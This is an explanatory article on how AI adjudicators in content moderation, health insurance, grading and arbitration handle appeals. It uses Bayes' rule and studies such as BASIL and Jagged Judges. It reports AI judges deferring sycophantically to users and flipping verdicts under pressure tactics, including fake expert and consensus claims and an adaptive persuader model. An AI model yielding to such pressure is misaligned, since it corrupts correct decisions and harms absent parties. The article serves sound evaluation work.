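# How AI adjudicators can accept sound appeals and resist pressure

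## What an appeal against an AI decision is and how it can fail

An appeal is a request to change a decision on the ground that it was wrong. Courts hear appeals, and most organisations that decide things about people have a simpler version, such as a form for contesting a parking fine or a second marker for an exam script. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a case affecting someone by applying stated rules, such as a platform's content policy, a marking scheme, an insurance plan or a contract. AI adjudicators now often make the first decision, and sometimes they also decide the appeal.

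Researchers mostly study AI judges, which are simpler than AI adjudicators. An AI judge is a language model asked for a verdict on a text, an answer or a case. Papers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An AI adjudicator may include an AI judge, but it also includes forms, databases and staff, so findings about judges only partly apply to adjudicators.

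A sound appeal brings relevant, true evidence or identifies a real error in the decision. Pressure is anything in an appeal that might change the decision but has no bearing on whether it was right, such as repetition, anger, claimed rank or fluent style. Pressure need not be dishonest. People whom an insurer wrongly refused have good reason to be angry, but those it rightly refused are angry too, so anger does not help to tell them apart. One letter can contain both a good argument and a lot of pressure.

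Language models have a known tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with the person they are talking to at the expense of accuracy, which makes them vulnerable to pressure. A good part of this probably comes from training chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is a problem in appeals because the appellant is usually the only party in the conversation, while others with a stake in the decision, such as the user who reported a post or the policyholders who share the cost of a claim, are absent.

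### Where AI now decides or drafts decisions

Content moderation has gone furthest in automating decisions. According to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems without human review. The share was 93.8% in the previous half-year, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's human moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

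Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is handing review work to language models. They have taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, and the company is aiming for 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta says that in its own tests the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports these figures along with employees' doubts. When it announced the plan in March, Meta (2026) said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It did not say who would hear an appeal over a single removed post. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the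 body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, saw promise in the plan but were uneasy about language models deciding which speech stays up. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked the company to publish its test results.

EU users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is about 225,000 a day, which gives platforms a reason to use AI on appeals as well. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in a supporting role at this stage, summarising long evidence for human reviewers and drafting the explanation that the user receives.

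Older classifiers turn a post into a score, which a user's written appeal cannot change. A language model can read the appeal alongside the policy, so it has some chance of following a good argument, but a bad argument may also persuade it.

Health insurers in the United States use AI mainly in utilization review, the process of deciding whether to pay for what a doctor recommends. In a 2024 survey of large insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization (approval that a doctor must obtain before treatment) and 44% for adjudicating claims. The shares are probably higher now. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and adds that there is little hard evidence on how well the tools work. The tools often determine whether a patient meets the requirements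 for a treatment, then write the recommendation and the correspondence. In many plans, a medical professional is supposed to review the denials. Few patients appeal, partly because they have trouble understanding the denial letter.

AI grading ranges from teachers pasting essays into a chatbot to state exams. In the 2023–24 school year, Texas began using an automated engine to score most written answers on its state school tests, with people rescoring a portion. That engine is much narrower than a chatbot. A student who dislikes a chatbot's mark can dispute it in the same chat window, and that appeal follows no set procedure.

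Arbitration, in which two parties agree to let a private third party settle their dispute, has moved more cautiously. The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider in the United States, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes on 3 November 2025, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial disputes too. Both sides must opt in, and the case must turn on documents alone. A case runs as follows:

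1. The parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator comments on the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's binding decision. The human arbitrator revises and issues it.

The parties don't see the analysis in the third step or the draft in the fourth. The association says in *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) that no award is final until the human arbitrator signs it, so by its own description the AI Arbitrator is a drafting tool and a person makes the decision.

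The tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association nevertheless cites early results of 20–25% faster resolution. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that the association has also claimed a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45. That would be a cut of 40% or more. These figures look more like estimates than measurements until the association publishes finished cases.

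A party that loses an arbitration has little recourse. US courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or showed bias, but they generally cannot review the arbitrator's reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone would probably not be enough to overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, and a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision did set an award aside for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. But most American parties can realistically get an AI's mistake corrected only before the award is issued.

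### The two failures

An adjudicator can refuse a sound appeal, or it can yield to an unsound one.

In insurance, the first failure could plausibly happen in two ways. Mello and colleagues worry that when an AI tool assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the medical reviewer starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They also point out that developers sometimes train tools on an insurer's past decisions. If the insurer has wrongly denied some treatment for years, the model learns to treat those denials as correct, and appeals against them go to that same system.

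Sycophancy is the obvious cause of the second failure, and tools that make appeals easy to write add to the problem. Vendors already sell software that drafts appeal letters for doctors' offices. Some of those letters will help patients overturn bad denials. But once anyone can get a polished letter in a minute, the quality of the writing is very little evidence that the appeal is sound.

The two failures also differ in who notices them. A patient whose sound appeal fails knows it and may complain, but when an unsound appeal succeeds, the appellant is content and the people harmed by the decision may never hear of it. An organisation that learns about its errors from complaints will therefore mostly learn about the sound appeals it rejected.

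Curing either failure alone is trivial. An adjudicator that never changes a decision never yields to pressure, and one that always changes its decision never refuses a sound appeal. Two terms help to show what is wrong with both. A corrective change is a change from a wrong decision to the right one, and a corrupting change is a change from the right decision to a wrong one. Suppose that 1,000 people appeal against yes-or-no decisions, and that the first decision was wrong for 300 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

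| Policy | Corrective changes | Corrupting changes | Wrong decisions at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never change | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Always change | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Change 31% at random | 93 | 217 | 424 |
| Change 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones | 240 | 70 | 130 |

An organisation can follow any of the first three policies without opening a letter. "Never change" does best of the three, but only because most of the first decisions in this example were right. If 700 of the 1,000 decisions had been wrong, "always change" would beat it. An organisation that trusts its first decisions can therefore conclude from the overall figures that "never change" is a reasonable policy, even though it leaves 300 people without what the rules owe them.

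The last two policies each change 310 decisions, so they have the same overturn rate (the share of decided appeals in which the first decision changes), but one leaves more than three times as many wrong decisions as the other. Counting how often a model holds its position under challenge also fails to show this difference. Training a model only to stand firm pushes it towards the first row, and training it only to accept correction pushes it towards the second. The design problem is to widen the gap between the 80% and the 10%, which requires an adjudicator that can tell sound appeals from unsound ones.

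One kind of error can do more harm than the other. A patient who goes without a necessary scan may lose far more than an insurer that pays for an unnecessary one. This difference is a reason to lower the standard for overturning a refusal, but it does not help the adjudicator tell sound appeal letters from unsound ones.

### Five letters about one scan

A patient's doctor asks an insurer to approve a scan of the lower back. The plan requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. The insurer's AI finds no physiotherapy on record and refuses. Five letters follow:

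- (a) The patient attaches the dated clinic record of six weeks of physiotherapy.
- (b) The patient is furious, and says so at length.
- (c) The patient sends a fluent letter that cites the high standing of the specialist who wants the scan. It adds no fact about the case.
- (d) The patient sends letter (c) for the fourth time.
- (e) The patient adds no evidence, but points to a clause in the plan that waives physiotherapy for people with growing weakness in a leg. The doctor's original request already mentions that weakness.

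Letters (a) and (e) are sound. It helps to consider each letter separately, as if the adjudicator had only that letter and the file, which for letter (d) includes the earlier copies.

Letters (a) and (e) are both sound, but for different reasons. The AI had applied the rule correctly to an incomplete file, and letter (a) supplies the missing clinic record. Letter (e) adds no evidence but shows that the AI misapplied the plan from the start. An insurer that reopens cases only for new evidence would accept (a) but reject (e). If it reopened them for any well-argued objection, it would accept (e) but also the unsound letter (c).

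Letters (c) and (e) are hard to tell apart because each is a competently written page with no attachment. To distinguish them, the adjudicator has to open the plan, find the clause, and check the patient's file for the weakness. Letter (a) also needs some checking, since a forged clinic record can look just like a real one.

Letters (b), (c) and (d) are unsound appeals, but the patient may still have a case. The patient who wrote the furious letter may well have done the six weeks of physiotherapy and not thought to attach the record. If so, giving way to the anger would be corrective, but only by luck. If the patient had done no physiotherapy and had no claim to the waiver, the same change would be corrupting. Nobody can tell from the letter alone which kind of change it would be. Testers can build cases in which they know the right answer and count both kinds, but an insurer with a live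 appeal usually cannot. A sensible reply to letter (b) might keep the refusal in place and ask whether the patient has a clinic record to send.

Procedures can favour one kind of sound appeal over the other without anyone intending it. In the American Arbitration Association's process, the parties can correct the AI's summaries, which allows something like letter (a). They do not see its analysis of the issues, so the human arbitrator has to catch any rule the AI misapplies there. Similarly, in insurance, Mello and colleagues note that predictive models reveal little about what drove a particular denial. A patient who does not know which rule the insurer applied cannot write letter (e).

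An appeal like these passes through several stages:

1. The adjudicator needs some measure of how far a letter should move it, given how sure the first decision was and how much the new material proves.
2. It reads the challenge, and at this point an AI judge may give way before it has weighed anything.
3. Rules settle which material counts and how closely the second decision-maker examines the first decision. Appeal courts have long practice in both.
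4. The adjudicator separates the facts in the letter from its tone, and from hardship, which some rules do allow to count.
5. Staff or software check the evidence for forgery and deal with appeals that an AI wrote.
6. A second decision-maker decides the case again, outside the conversation in which the appellant applied the pressure.
7. The organisation answers repeat appeals such as letter (d), brings in a person where the case needs one, and closes the matter.

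Platforms, insurers and examiners then include closed cases in the overturn rates they report. Developers can use records of these cases, along with purpose-built tests, to check and train an adjudicator on both sound and unsound appeals.

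## How far an appeal should move a decision

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, so it gives a measure of how far an appeal should move an adjudicator. It is easiest to use with odds. If 10% of an insurer's scan refusals are wrong, there is one wrong refusal for every nine right ones, and the odds that a given refusal was wrong are 1 to 9. Updating takes one multiplication:

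*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the decision was wrong than if it was right. Letter (a) comes with a dated clinic record. Suppose the insurer has verified the record with the clinic, and that 80% of wrongly refused patients have such a record, as do 4% of rightly refused ones, since clinics sometimes make clerical mistakes. (The numbers for the scan are invented, here and below.) The ratio is 80 to 4, or 20. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 20 gives 20 to 9, so the probability that the refusal was wrong is 20/29, or 69%.

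Letter (b) expresses only anger. If rightly refused patients write angry letters as often as wrongly refused ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. Wrongly refused patients may be slightly angrier, but a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability only to 11%. In these terms, pressure is anything that moves the adjudicator despite having a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, the same clinic record would raise the probability that this refusal was wrong to 17%. If 30% were wrong, it would raise it to 90%. An insurer can estimate its starting odds by carefully reassessing a random sample of refusals. It can't get them from appealed cases alone, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

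### The appeal itself as evidence

Suppose that 10% of an insurer's refusals are wrong, and that 30% of wrongly refused patients appeal, compared with 10% of rightly refused ones. An appeal then has a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the probability that the refusal was wrong from 10% to 25% (from odds of 1:9 to 3:9) before anyone reads the appeal. Of 1,000 refusals, 100 are wrong, and 30 of those patients appeal while 70 do not. Another 90 appeals come from the 900 rightly refused patients, so 30 of the 120 appeals, or 25%, are against wrong refusals.

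If the envelope contains the verified record, the odds rise to 60 to 9.

| What the adjudicator takes into account | Odds that the refusal was wrong | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refusal alone | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| An angry letter, ignoring the fact that someone appealed | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A verified record, ignoring the fact that someone appealed | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The fact of an appeal, with nothing else | 3 to 9 | 25% |
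| The fact of an appeal and a verified record | 60 to 9 | 87% |

The last row assumes that the record's ratio of 20 still holds among people who appeal. In general, each new ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that wronged people appeal more often because losing parties know things about the court's errors that the court does not. A right of appeal uses that knowledge with little work for the higher court, which hears only the cases that someone brings to it.

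The cost of appealing can discourage appeals against correct decisions without discouraging appeals against wrong ones. Suppose a scan is worth $1,000 to a patient, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time if the refusal was wrong and 30% if it was right. An appeal is then worth $800 to a wrongly refused patient and $300 to a rightly refused one. If appealing costs $500 in time and trouble, only the wrongly refused patient will appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the general condition that the cost must lie between the two values. The state can add a fee if the cost is too low, or a subsidy if it is too high.

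Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, thought Shavell's scheme would collapse once judges noticed how it worked. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge should reverse every decision that is appealed. But then everyone who loses has a reason to appeal, and judges can no longer infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz accepted that Shavell had seen the problem and had proposed procedural rules that forbid judges from treating an appeal as evidence of error, but he doubted that judges would follow them. Shavell replied that they apparently do. Teachers of civil procedure had agreed with him that it would be unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for the judgment.

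In later models, the judges make the inference. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2005) describes a two-level court system in which the only parties who appeal are those who should have won, provided that the reviewing court's chance of finding the truth for itself exceeds 1 − c/d, where c is the cost of appealing and d is the amount at stake. Below that threshold, some parties who deserved to lose appeal too. If appealing costs a tenth of the stake, the court must find the truth more than 90% of the time. Letters that an AI writes in a minute lower the cost of appealing, which pushes the requirement towards 100%.

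Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, found a related problem. If a court has fewer resources and so relies more on the fact of an appeal, that signal can become less reliable, leaving the court less well informed. An organisation that treats persistence as a sign of merit to reduce its reviewing work could have the same problem.

Actual courts are far from perfect sorting. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. Some of those probably deserved to succeed, but it would be surprising if most did.

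A bigger weakness, at least for insurers and platforms, is that appealing costs some people more than others. Suppose an appeal is worth $800 to a patient who was wrongly refused and $300 to one who was rightly refused. One patient's clinic has staff who file appeals, so appealing costs that patient $100 of effort. Another patient is ill and has no help, so appealing costs $900. The patient with help always appeals and the patient without help never does, so the insurer learns from an appeal only that the patient had help. No single fee fixes this. For each patient to appeal only when wrongly refused, the patient with help would have to pay an extra $200 to $700, while the patient without help would need a subsidy of $100 to $600.

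People also misjudge their chances, and some cannot tell that the insurer wronged them. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) concludes that appeal courts will do little to correct errors if parties are pessimistic enough. An adjudicator that gives a lot of weight to the fact of an appeal therefore favours confident people with time and help. Treating silence as acceptance has the same effect, and puts the 70 patients who never wrote at a disadvantage.

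### Arguments that add no facts

Letter (e) seems hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because everything it points to was already in the plan and the doctor's request. If the insurer's AI had drawn every conclusion that followed from its file, the letter would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the angry letter.

But the AI had not drawn that conclusion, and no real decision-maker draws every conclusion its information supports. Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner that does. A real one can learn by being shown where to look. The useful evidence is what the adjudicator finds when it checks. Finding both the clause in the plan and the weakness in the file is very likely if the refusal was wrong for the stated reason and almost impossible if it was right. If the clause does not exist, the appeal has lost its only argument, and the odds that the refusal was wrong should fall.

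Letter (e) also differs in this way from letter (c), the fluent one about the specialist's high standing. The adjudicator can check whether the specialist is eminent, but that doesn't affect whether the plan covers the scan.

Research on sycophancy does not always account for letters like (e). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates pressure messages, which assert disagreement without new information, from evidence messages, which supply it, for example in a reference note. This distinction works well for an experiment on factual questions, but an adjudicator trained to move only for new information would probably reject letter (e).

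Once the adjudicator has read letter (c), a second copy is just as likely to arrive whether or not the refusal was wrong, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying by the first letter's ratio again would be a mistake. Suppose an adjudicator gives a weak argument a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the refusal was wrong from 10% to 14%. If it counts four copies as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times, a factor of about 5, and arrives at 36%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) discusses this error in language models.

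The same caution applies to letters from different people. If three doctors each examined the patient, their letters provide three pieces of evidence, though not fully independent ones, but if all three copied the same note, the letters provide roughly one.

A repeated argument may still deserve an answer if nobody addressed it the first time. The adjudicator should then base any change to its decision on what it finds when it reads the argument properly, regardless of how often the argument was repeated.

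### The threshold for reversal

A probability does not settle whether to reverse a decision, because the two possible mistakes may have different costs. Let p be the probability that the refusal was wrong, L the harm of leaving a wrong refusal in place, and R the harm of reversing a right one. Keeping the refusal costs p × L on average, and reversing it costs (1 − p) × R. Reversal is the cheaper choice when

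*p > R / (R + L)*

If a missed scan and an unnecessary one do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the verified record alone puts the probability above that, without counting the appeal. If a missed scan does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 20%. For a platform deciding whether to restore an account it closed for fraud, wrongly restoring it might be the worse mistake. If that did three times as much harm as wrongly keeping the account closed, the threshold would be 75%, and evidence that brought the probability to 69% would fall just short.

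A bare appeal already raises the probability to 25%, above the 20% threshold, so the insurer should apparently approve every scan that anyone appeals for. Schwartz's objection fully applies here, because once patients learned this, those who had been rightly refused would appeal as readily as everyone else. The likelihood ratio of an appeal would then drop to 1, and the probability would return to 10%.

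The 25% is probably better used to decide how closely to look at an appeal. Shavell's 2010 article supports something like this. It compares a full appeal with a brief discretionary review, in which the higher court looks quickly at the case and decides whether to hear it. In the article's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a brief review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The brief review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%.

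If the initial chance of reversal is 15%, neither procedure is worth its cost. A full appeal would bring an expected benefit of only $37,500. On these figures, the brief review becomes worth its cost at about 23%, and above about 69% it is better to go straight to the full appeal. Shavell would let appellants choose between the two procedures, since they initially know the most about their own prospects.

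Courts and insurers have very different costs, but the same structure applies. When software can do the brief review for very little money, the lower threshold, which determines whether an appeal gets that review, falls nearly to zero. Almost any appeal is then worth a quick check for a record to verify or a clause to look up, and the adjudicator should decide whether to reverse based on what the check finds.

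### Evidence that the first decision left out

An adjudicator also needs to know which new material ought to change the outcome. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal answer for systems that predict something hidden about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay. The system it describes turns a person's recorded features, X, into a probability and decides "yes" if it exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold reflects how much risk of each mistake the organisation accepts, so it serves the same purpose as the threshold for reversal.

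They define *overruling evidence* as further features, E, that would flip a correctly made decision:

*d(X) ≠ d(X, E)*

Here d(X) is the decision that the threshold gives when the probability rests on X alone, and d(X, E) is the decision when it rests on both X and E. In their example, a school accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. The school may have judged correctly on the evidence it had, but the same standard gives a different result when the new evidence is included.

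On this definition, whether evidence overrules a decision depends on both the evidence and the threshold. A clinic record that raises the probability from 10% to 69% overrules the refusal if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 75%.

New features are only one of the paper's three grounds for reversal. Another is an error in the recorded features, which fits letter (a) if the insurer's file wrongly listed no physiotherapy. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If developers train ten models that differ only in arbitrary choices, and three would approve an application that the other seven refuse, at least three of the ten are wrong about this person, whichever answer is right. This disagreement could help set the starting odds, since a case that splits the models deserves more doubt than one on which they all agree.

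Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that, with a decision threshold of 50%, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the system makes the best possible use of the evidence each time. At other thresholds, the expected number can rise, but the expected total of errors weighted by their seriousness cannot. The result is attractive for anyone who wants organisations to accept new material on appeal.

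An auditor who only counts errors could conclude that new evidence had made decisions worse when it had reduced the total harm. In the scan example, an insurer has refused 1,000 scans, and 15% of the refusals are wrong. A missed scan does four times the harm of an unnecessary one, so the insurer reverses a refusal only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%. At 15%, all the refusals stand, which leaves 150 missed scans and a total harm of 600, counting each unnecessary scan as 1. New evidence then divides the patients into 500 whose refusals have a 25% chance of being wrong and 500 whose refusals have a 5% chance. The insurer reverses the first 500. This produces 375 unnecessary scans and leaves 25 missed ones, so errors rise to 400 but total harm falls to 475.

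The practical limits are more serious. Organisations do not have a model that can turn any document into a new probability, so the person appealing must explain why the drafts or the bank letter should change the estimate. This often becomes a negotiation. Answering every submission could be expensive. Sometimes no overruling evidence exists, even for a decision that turns out to be wrong. The paper's example is a borrower with terrible prospects who later wins the lottery and repays the loan. The paper also assumes that both sides want the right answer. It leaves open who should provide and weigh the evidence when their interests conflict, as they often do in insurance.

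### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Language models remove one of those limits, since they can read almost any document that an appellant sends, but they may not then move by the right amount. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on problems ranging from philosophical examples to numerical benchmarks and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation.

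Some departures from Bayes' rule would matter in appeals. Under the rule, the order of the evidence should not matter. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a mock-trial experiment in which models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not fix this. A patient who attached a good clinic record and then added a weak second argument might do worse than one who attached only the record. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of seven open-weight models, found that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence but sometimes moved too far. Models that took part in a simulated conversation also favoured the user more than models that only observed the same evidence.

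The most detailed attempt to separate deference to the user from reasonable updating is BASIL, short for Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, started from the point that a user's opinion can itself be evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily being sycophantic. They asked models how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. For each case, the procedure went as follows:

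1. The model gives the probability of an outcome before seeing the evidence.
2. It estimates how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true, and how likely if it were false.
3. The researchers put these numbers into Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude.
4. The model gives its own probability after seeing the evidence, and the researchers compare the two.

The fourth step had three versions: one with no opinion attached, one in which a named third party believed in the outcome, and one in which the user believed in it. The third-party version is a control. If a model moves further when the user holds the belief than when the third party does, the extra movement is deference to the user.

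BASIL measures movement in log-odds, which convert directly into likelihood ratios. The table shows how much the user's stated belief multiplied the model's odds, on average, when the researchers asked the model once for a probability.

| Model | User's belief, compared with no opinion | User's belief, compared with a third party's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.2 | × 1.1 |
| Phi-4 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
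| GPT-4o-mini | × 1.5 | × 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | × 1.7 | × 1.9 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | × 1.9 | × 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |

Everyone who appeals believes the decision was wrong, so saying so should add nothing to the fact of the appeal. If these multipliers carried over to the scan, an appellant's "I believe you are wrong" would move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 25% to about 28%, and the smallest Llama model to about 52%, past a 50% threshold. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may differ in size in the models that organisations now use.

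The models' stated probabilities also differed from those implied by their own estimates when no one had offered an opinion. The typical gap (the root mean square error) ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's belief raised or lowered this gap by only a few points overall.

That small average combines two opposite effects. When a model had already moved too far, deference to the user increased the error by 3 to 21 points. The definitions guarantee some increase, since the user's belief pushed the model further in the same direction, but they don't determine its size. When a model had moved too little, deference usually pushed it closer to the right answer by accident. An AI adjudicator that gives too little weight to documents and too much to appellants could therefore look well balanced on average while treating individual appeals badly.

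One of the two kinds of remedy Atwell and colleagues tried was calibration, which corrects a model's stated probabilities using known outcomes. Correcting only the starting probabilities made the models less consistent, but also correcting the final ones reduced the gap.

The other remedy was further training, which the researchers tested on the smallest Llama model. BayesSFT trained it on 600 of its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO rewarded it for preferring the more consistent of two answers. Both reduced the gap. BayesDPO also cut the model's total shift towards the user from a factor of 3.2 to 2.0. BayesSFT cut it to 2.2 when they asked once, but the shift grew when they asked five times and combined the answers. After BayesSFT, the model treated the user and a stranger much more alike, partly because it had begun to defer to strangers.

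A model can be consistent with its own estimates even when those estimates are wrong. If it considers clinic records useless as evidence, it can ignore letter (a) without violating Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests that current models could handle complex updates with suitable tools, and an insurer could have ordinary code do the multiplying, but it would still need to know how strongly a clinic record supports an appeal. It could learn this by auditing closed cases. If the true likelihood ratio is 5 instead of 20, an appeal with a verified record brings the probability to 63%, not 87%.

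## How AI judges give way when challenged

A small shift in an AI judge's probabilities may not change its verdict, which is what affects the appellant. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often pressure changes the verdict. It tested models as judges, whereas most earlier work tested them as assistants answering a user's questions. For most tasks, the researchers could check whether a change corrected an error or introduced one.

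### Nine models under rising pressure

Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each did 14 judging tasks. They judged whether a chatbot's reply broke a safety policy, whether a statement was toxic, whether an AI had written a text, and whether a political answer hedged or refused. Seven tasks had two possible verdicts, and the other seven used a five-point scale for the same questions.

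Each trial began with a verdict under no pressure. One of six kinds of challenge followed, and it could go on for ten messages:

1. Mild doubt: the message asks whether the judge is sure and tells it to reconsider.
2. Counterargument: a short argument for the opposite verdict, which a language model wrote in advance.
3. Claimed expertise: a similar argument, attributed to an expert with 15 years of experience.
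4. Claimed consensus: three arguments, attributed to three independent reviewers who all reached the opposite verdict.
5. Mixture: the four kinds above, in random order.
6. Persuader: another language model reads the conversation and writes each new message in response to the judge's latest reasons.

The expert and the reviewers did not exist. The researchers also measured how often verdicts change without a good reason, by asking the same question again, adding a string of random characters, or swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Depending on the model, 2–9% of verdicts changed.

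Pressure changed many more verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the first, averaged over the models. On the five-point scale, a verdict generally had to move at least two points to count as changed.

| Challenge | Yes/no, after 1 message | Yes/no, after 10 | Five-point, after 1 | Five-point, after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
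| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Claimed expertise | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Claimed consensus | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Mixture | 22% | 37% | 9% | 24% |
| Persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

The study's headline figures are higher, at 25–71% under scripted pressure and 62–91% under the persuader. Both are ranges across tasks and come from the harsher end of the results. The 25–71% range matches the yes/no tasks under claimed consensus, but on one five-point safety task, a plain counterargument changed only 2% of verdicts. For the 62–91% range, a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuader models changed it, whereas a single persuader changed about half. The table's figures therefore roughly apply to an appellant with one letter-writing tool, and the headline figures are closer for one who can try three.

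Claimed consensus had the strongest effect at first, but that effect levelled off around the fourth message. It also came with three arguments, while claimed expertise came with one, so the extra arguments may explain some of its strength. Mild doubt, counterargument and claimed expertise had almost no further effect after the second message. Only the persuader's effect kept growing through all ten messages.

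The models differed a lot in how often they kept their verdicts. Averaged over every kind of challenge, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% and GPT-5 kept 42%. An organisation could not have predicted this by asking each model the same question several times. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent of the nine models when asked again, changing 9% of its verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent, changing 2%, yet it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

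The model that writes the appeal might also matter. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70% of verdicts when it argued against itself, but 47% against other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing 19% against itself and 36% against other companies' models.

### Yes/no verdicts and five-point scales

A five-point scale looks much safer than a yes/no verdict after one message, but the advantage is much smaller after ten. Some of the early difference comes from how the study counts changes. Any change in a yes/no verdict counts as switching sides, whereas on a five-point scale a slip from 4 to 3 doesn't count, but a later slip from 3 to 2 does. The study found that yes/no verdicts tended to change at the first message or not at all, while five-point verdicts drifted.

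A small change in a rating can still decide a real case. If a platform removes posts rated 4 or higher, a drop from 4 to 3 restores the post, even though the study would record no change. The scale is probably most useful as a warning, because staff can see a rating start to fall before it crosses the removal threshold.

The direction of the changes also seemed to depend on the scale. Changes on the yes/no scale were more often towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while changes on the five-point scale were more often towards the more lenient one. The researchers suspect this difference comes from how the scales work, but it could also come from the mix of first verdicts. Each argument opposed the first verdict, so a judge that began by calling most items safe had more chances to change towards "unsafe".

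The wording of a yes/no question can also matter. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven recent models, once with a line of pressure from the user and once without it. They asked both whether an act was wrong and whether the same act was acceptable, so a consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one question. Under pressure, the models' answers to the two questions, taken together, often shifted towards "no". "Should this post come down?" and "Should this post stay up?" could therefore produce different outcomes for the same appeal, so a careful platform would ask both.

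### Whether the judges could tell good challenges from bad ones

Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* labeled the right answer. In these, 56–63% of the judges' changes under the five scripted kinds of pressure were from a right answer to a wrong one, as were 70% under the persuader. The researchers conclude that the judges' sycophancy outweighs any accurate reassessment, but these percentages alone cannot establish that.

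Suppose a judge gets 60% of its yes/no verdicts right, then changes some at random without reading the challenge. About 60% of the changes will be corrupting, simply because 60% of the verdicts it could change were right. To find out whether a judge does better than this, one needs its first-verdict accuracy. If *a* is the share of first verdicts that were right and *s* is the corrupting share of the changes, then

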